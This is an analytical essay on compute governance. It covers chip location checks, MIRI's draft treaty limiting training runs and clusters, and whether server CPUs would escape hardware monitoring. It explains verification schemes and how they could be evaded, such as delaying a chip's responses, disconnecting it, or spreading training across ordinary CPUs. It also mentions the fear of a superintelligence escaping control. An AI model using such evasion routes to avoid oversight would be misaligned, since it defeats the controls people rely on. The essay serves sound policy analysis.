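Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer but cannot make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could rule out Shenzhen if the answer came back in less than 25 milliseconds.

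CPUs could do this too. Intel's and AMD's recent server processors already contain secret keys that let cloud customers check what software is running on a rented machine. But the Chip Security Act defined covered chips by export classification, so it would apply only to CPUs that reach the 3A090 scores. The millions of server CPUs already in use would remain outside the system, and an owner could disconnect a newer one from the internet. A chip's failure to respond might prompt an inspection, but the chip would keep working.

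Other proposals would limit how many chips a customer can link together, or require a regularly renewed licence for a chip to run at full speed. Limits on linking are harder to apply to CPUs. Large GPU clusters use dedicated connections between chips, which the manufacturer could restrict, but CPU servers can exchange data through ordinary network cards from many suppliers.

A licence for the matrix unit, AMX, looks more practical. Intel has already sold Xeons with some special-purpose circuits switched off until the customer pays to activate them. If it did the same with AMX, an unlicensed Xeon could still run ordinary software, and it could multiply matrices on its vector unit at about an eighth of the speed. The 6980P's TPP at base speed would fall from about 4,200 to 520.

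## A proposed treaty that limits AI by counting chips

Current rules don't restrict most server CPUs, but a treaty meant to prevent every dangerous training run in the world might have to. One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training, hardware and research. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

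MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist yet. The draft is still a good test of the premise about specialised chips, because its main hardware limit is based on computing capacity. About 60 of Intel's largest server CPUs would reach that limit.

### The limits on training runs and clusters

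The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | FlashLM |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only | Fugaku-LLM, 3 × 10²² |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10²⁴ |

A stricter ban, at 10²³ operations, applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models' weights are already public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they may be able to prevent large modifications.

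Inspectors can enforce these rules only if they know what a computer is doing, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation.

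At that speed, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size. The low limit leaves a margin for progress in training efficiency that the treaty fails to prevent. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in less than six years those chips could train an equally capable model in about two years.

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and put them under monitoring, although an appendix to the draft allows two years for the smallest ones. Owners could keep their chips, but those with clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move the chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. Inspectors would continuously check how the chips were used, with methods such as cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared calculations. A facility would have to switch off its AI hardware if inspectors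 could not tell whether it was obeying the rules. The coalition could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with military attacks on the hardware.

### Does the draft cover CPUs?

The proposed treaty clearly covers large CPU clusters. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that the coalition must monitor any cluster above the limit if its chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". This is sensible because, at the speeds given earlier, LineShine could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, and the whole of Fugaku could do so in about 54 days.

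Other articles treat AI chips as a separate category, defined as chips designed mainly for AI and possibly hardware that can be effectively repurposed for it. They leave the precise definition to an unwritten annex. The coalition would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. For other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which include practically all modern CPUs, it would control only sales to non-members.

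Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix circuits. LineShine's LX2 has both. The Xeon 6980P has matrix circuits (AMX) but uses ordinary memory, and the older Xeon 8380 has neither. The annex would therefore have to specify whether a Xeon with AMX counts as an AI chip. If it does, the coalition would have to track millions of server CPUs from the factory.

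### The cluster limit in server CPUs

The draft defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a score of 15,824 on total processing performance (TPP), the metric used in US export controls. The two definitions agree for an H100 but not for every CPU.

| Processor | Number at the limit, by operations | Number at the limit, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 |
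| Xeon 6980P, at base speed | 60 | 60 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 66 | 33 |
| SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | 286 | 286 |
| A64FX (Fugaku) | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Xeon 8380, no matrix unit | 2,700 | 1,340 |

The LX2's TPP is highest with 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of chips needed. The Xeon 8380 has no fast 16-bit arithmetic, so the first column counts its 32-bit operations, each of which adds twice as much TPP as a 16-bit one. If inspectors used the 6980P's maximum all-core clock speed, 3.2 billion cycles per second, 38 of those chips would be enough. The separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes corresponds to 40 LX2s, counting only their high-bandwidth memory.

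Sixty Xeon 6980Ps fill 30 ordinary servers in one or two racks. The processors would cost about $1.1 million at the launch price. A company with less powerful 32-core Xeons would reach the limit with about 240 processors in 120 servers. The draft counts chips in the same place as a networked cluster, even if they never work on the same task, so a company's payroll, email and web servers would all count together.

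If the limit applied equally to all CPUs, it would cover the computer rooms of many banks, hospitals and universities, as well as almost every large cloud data centre. A cloud site with 50,000 old two-processor servers would have about 75 times the limit. Most companies would be far below 1,000 H100-equivalents (about 3,800 6980Ps or 84,000 8380s by TPP), so the rule on moving small clusters would force them to move their servers out of their own computer rooms and into a monitored facility.

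Scher and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They expect some military and intelligence data centres to exceed the limit while doing work unrelated to AI, and suggest less intrusive checks for these sites. The draft also allows at most 20 surprise inspections per country each year, which suits a few suspicious sites better than thousands of ordinary ones.

Leaving the treaty would also be harder. A departing country has to hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters. If those included CPUs, the country would lose the computers that run its banks and public services, so governments might hesitate to join.

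### How CPUs change the four properties of hardware

Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through compute because the hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies make it. The change from using CPUs is easiest to see in a 100-day training run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's threshold for a ban, at the utilisation assumed for the earlier training runs.

| | Chips | Power, megawatts |
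|---|---|---|
| H100 | 290 | 0.4 |
| Xeon 6980P | 2,200 | 1.1 |
| Xeon 8380 | 98,000 | 27 |

CPUs make the site larger, and with the old Xeons it would use about as much electricity as 20,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think satellites can find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents by their buildings, substations and heat, but a 27-megawatt site full of ordinary servers looks like any other data centre. They rate detection as uncertain for clusters of 1,000 and quite difficult for those below 100. The run on new Xeons would therefore be hard to find even by size, since its capacity is only about 585 H100-equivalents.

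Building AI on CPUs would weaken **exclusion** the most. The coalition could refuse to sell AI chips to a country outside the treaty, and the draft lets it restrict CPUs too. But CPUs would still be sold freely inside the coalition.

Inspectors could still count CPUs by using total processing performance (TPP) to compare them with an H100. But they would have to agree on a clock speed and a number format for each CPU model, and either choice can change the TPP score by half or more.

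Intel and AMD still supply most server CPUs, but most of these don't need high-bandwidth memory, one of the main bottlenecks for AI chips. The newest CPUs do share another bottleneck, advanced lithography machines, but China's production of its own processors weakens it.

### What inspectors could check

Most published work on verification deals with specialised chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs without showing inspectors a developer's secrets:

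1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the neural network in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights.

Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that an owner could not leave some out. If a forbidden run used a share u of the owner's chips, and each of those chips saved at least one copy with probability w, then the chance of catching the run by inspecting s chips is

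1 − (1 − u × w)^s.

Having more chips does not in itself make sampling harder. Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s and uses 290 of them for the 100-day run above. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, w is almost 1, and inspecting 78 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. An owner with the same peak speed in Xeon 6980Ps would have about 37,700 of them and use 2,200. Because utilisation is lower, the run takes up a larger share of the chips, so 39 inspections would give the same chance.

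The calculation works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips and every chip saves copies of its memory. If the 2,200 Xeons were among 10 million server CPUs in a country, inspectors would need more than 10,000 inspections to reach the same confidence. An ordinary server's memory also contains customer records and other private data, so many more people would object to saving copies of it.

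Shavit limits the system to specialised data-centre chips because the largest training runs would be much less efficient without them. He acknowledges that the system cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on unmonitored hardware, including non-specialised chips. As CPUs become more capable, larger runs can escape detection. He also rejects monitoring people's personal computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

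Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also concentrate on large operations, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. They drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
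- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies.

They think that each method could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that states could evade the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on them.

The last three would carry over to CPUs with little change, but the technical methods would need new work. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the declared uses of AI chips and checking that nobody has undeclared chips. If CPUs sufficed, the second task would grow from finding hidden AI data centres to checking what ordinary data centres do.

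### Are operations the right thing to count?

Some researchers doubt that limits on training operations would work even if governments could enforce them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called existing thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let small models outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold covers the wrong models. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

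Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Before training starts, a regulator can estimate how many operations it will take, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. They therefore consider a threshold a good first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not enough to decide what safeguards a model needs.

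Scher and colleagues go further and would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. They would rather limit what a model can do, but say nobody can predict this reliably before training. Their draft answers part of Hooker's criticism by letting the coalition's technical body change the thresholds. The body's director could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, and the body would test models from permitted runs to see how a model's ability depends on the number of operations used to train it.

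Hooker's objection applies equally to GPUs and CPUs, because an operation counts the same on both. But if better methods make small runs dangerous, the coalition has to lower its limits, and each reduction subjects more ordinary CPU servers to them.

### Covering only some CPUs

A government could monitor only CPUs with matrix units, which would cover LineShine and clusters of recent Xeons. The US export entry already has a similar effect, though it uses performance scores. A developer with old Xeons would still need 98,000 of them to reach the ban threshold in 100 days, and few organisations could assemble that many.

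The drawback is that matrix units are becoming common. Many companies have bought Xeons with AMX for reasons unrelated to AI, and ACE, the shared Intel and AMD standard, would bring matrix units to laptops. Chip makers could also sell slower versions that fall just below any threshold, as they might under the export rules.

Another option is a separate limit for CPUs based on realistic training speed. By the draft's calculation, sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At 20 per cent utilisation, about 300 Xeon 6980Ps or 13,000 Xeon 8380s could do the same. A limit at that level would exempt far more companies than one at 60 Xeons, though it would still cover large cloud sites. It would also depend on how good today's software is. On LineShine, better software alone made training ten times as fast on one node, so a generous limit might soon be too high.

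### Watching large sites and their networks

Shavit discusses two options for governments if training on consumer graphics chips becomes practical. They could search for data centres directly, much as nuclear inspectors search for undeclared facilities, or regulate the high-capacity switches that connect many chips. Both ideas also apply to CPUs, since the GPT-4-sized run on Xeons would need a very fast network too.

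The draft treaty already allows the coalition to restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that a site can run models but not train large ones. If a similar rule covered CPUs, a bank might be able to keep its servers without inspectors examining its programs, as long as its network was too slow for training. Cloud companies and scientific centres need fast networks for other work, so they would still face inspections. Network equipment is also hard to control, as GAO noted in 2000.

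The draft also mentions restricting which number formats a chip may use, but this would limit AI less on CPUs than on GPUs. An H100 restricted to 64-bit arithmetic loses about 93 per cent of its 16-bit speed, whereas an LX2 loses 75 per cent. A Xeon 8380 loses about half of its 32-bit speed. The smaller difference in speed between formats makes these CPUs good at simulation, but it also makes it harder to block AI on them without blocking simulation.

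### Controlling chip factories

MIRI argues that the agreement could work without worldwide membership if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Controlling the factories would help in governing CPUs, because there are far fewer advanced factories than data centres. Inspectors at a factory could record how fast each new chip design multiplies matrices, whatever its maker called it.

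However, factory controls do not affect processors already in use. They would also hurt outsiders much more than a ban on AI chips does, because the rule on 28-nanometre technology also covers phones, cars and ordinary servers. The draft would let the coalition limit the annual production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. A similar cap on server CPUs would be very unpopular in a year when buyers already wait months for them.

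### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues consider limits on research necessary because of algorithmic progress, though they call such limits controversial and normally a bad idea. If the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year, the largest safe cluster shrinks at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 in three years. A single server with two Xeon 6980Ps has roughly that capacity, so it could then exceed the limit. They warn that unless algorithmic progress stops, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous.

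The draft would therefore restrict research that greatly reduces the computing power needed for general AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips or ways of making them. SLIDE might have fallen under the first category if its method had worked for language models. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might also have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, which could affect ACE.

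To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which seems manageable, but that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and around a million work at the most relevant hardware companies. It also acknowledges that work on new kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. If such work could succeed on CPUs, the treaty would depend almost entirely on its research limits, which are the hardest to verify and the greatest threat to academic freedom.

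### Buying time

A less ambitious view is that hardware controls delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and that governments should use the delay. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain the reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of ability (the "access effect"), and those with the most computing power can build still better models (the "performance effect"). The largest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others will have it later.

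Governments could require these developers to test for dangerous abilities and report them, then prepare before the abilities spread. For example, software companies could fix the weaknesses a new model finds, and laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA. This approach does not need inspectors in every server room, and it would still be useful if advanced AI could be built on CPUs alone. But it relies on the developers being honest about what they find, and on defences being ready in time.

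Scher and colleagues welcome such preparation but think it is not enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against, and even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have the ability first. Their larger objection is that nobody could adapt after a superintelligence escaped control. Anyone who shares that fear will also worry that the leading developers are the most likely to build one, because they reach each new ability first.

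The value of a delay depends on which danger a government is worried about. Two years might be enough to protect hospitals and power companies against a new kind of cyberattack. Scher and colleagues want the time for research on controlling superintelligence, and because nobody knows how long that research will take, their proposed treaty has no end date.
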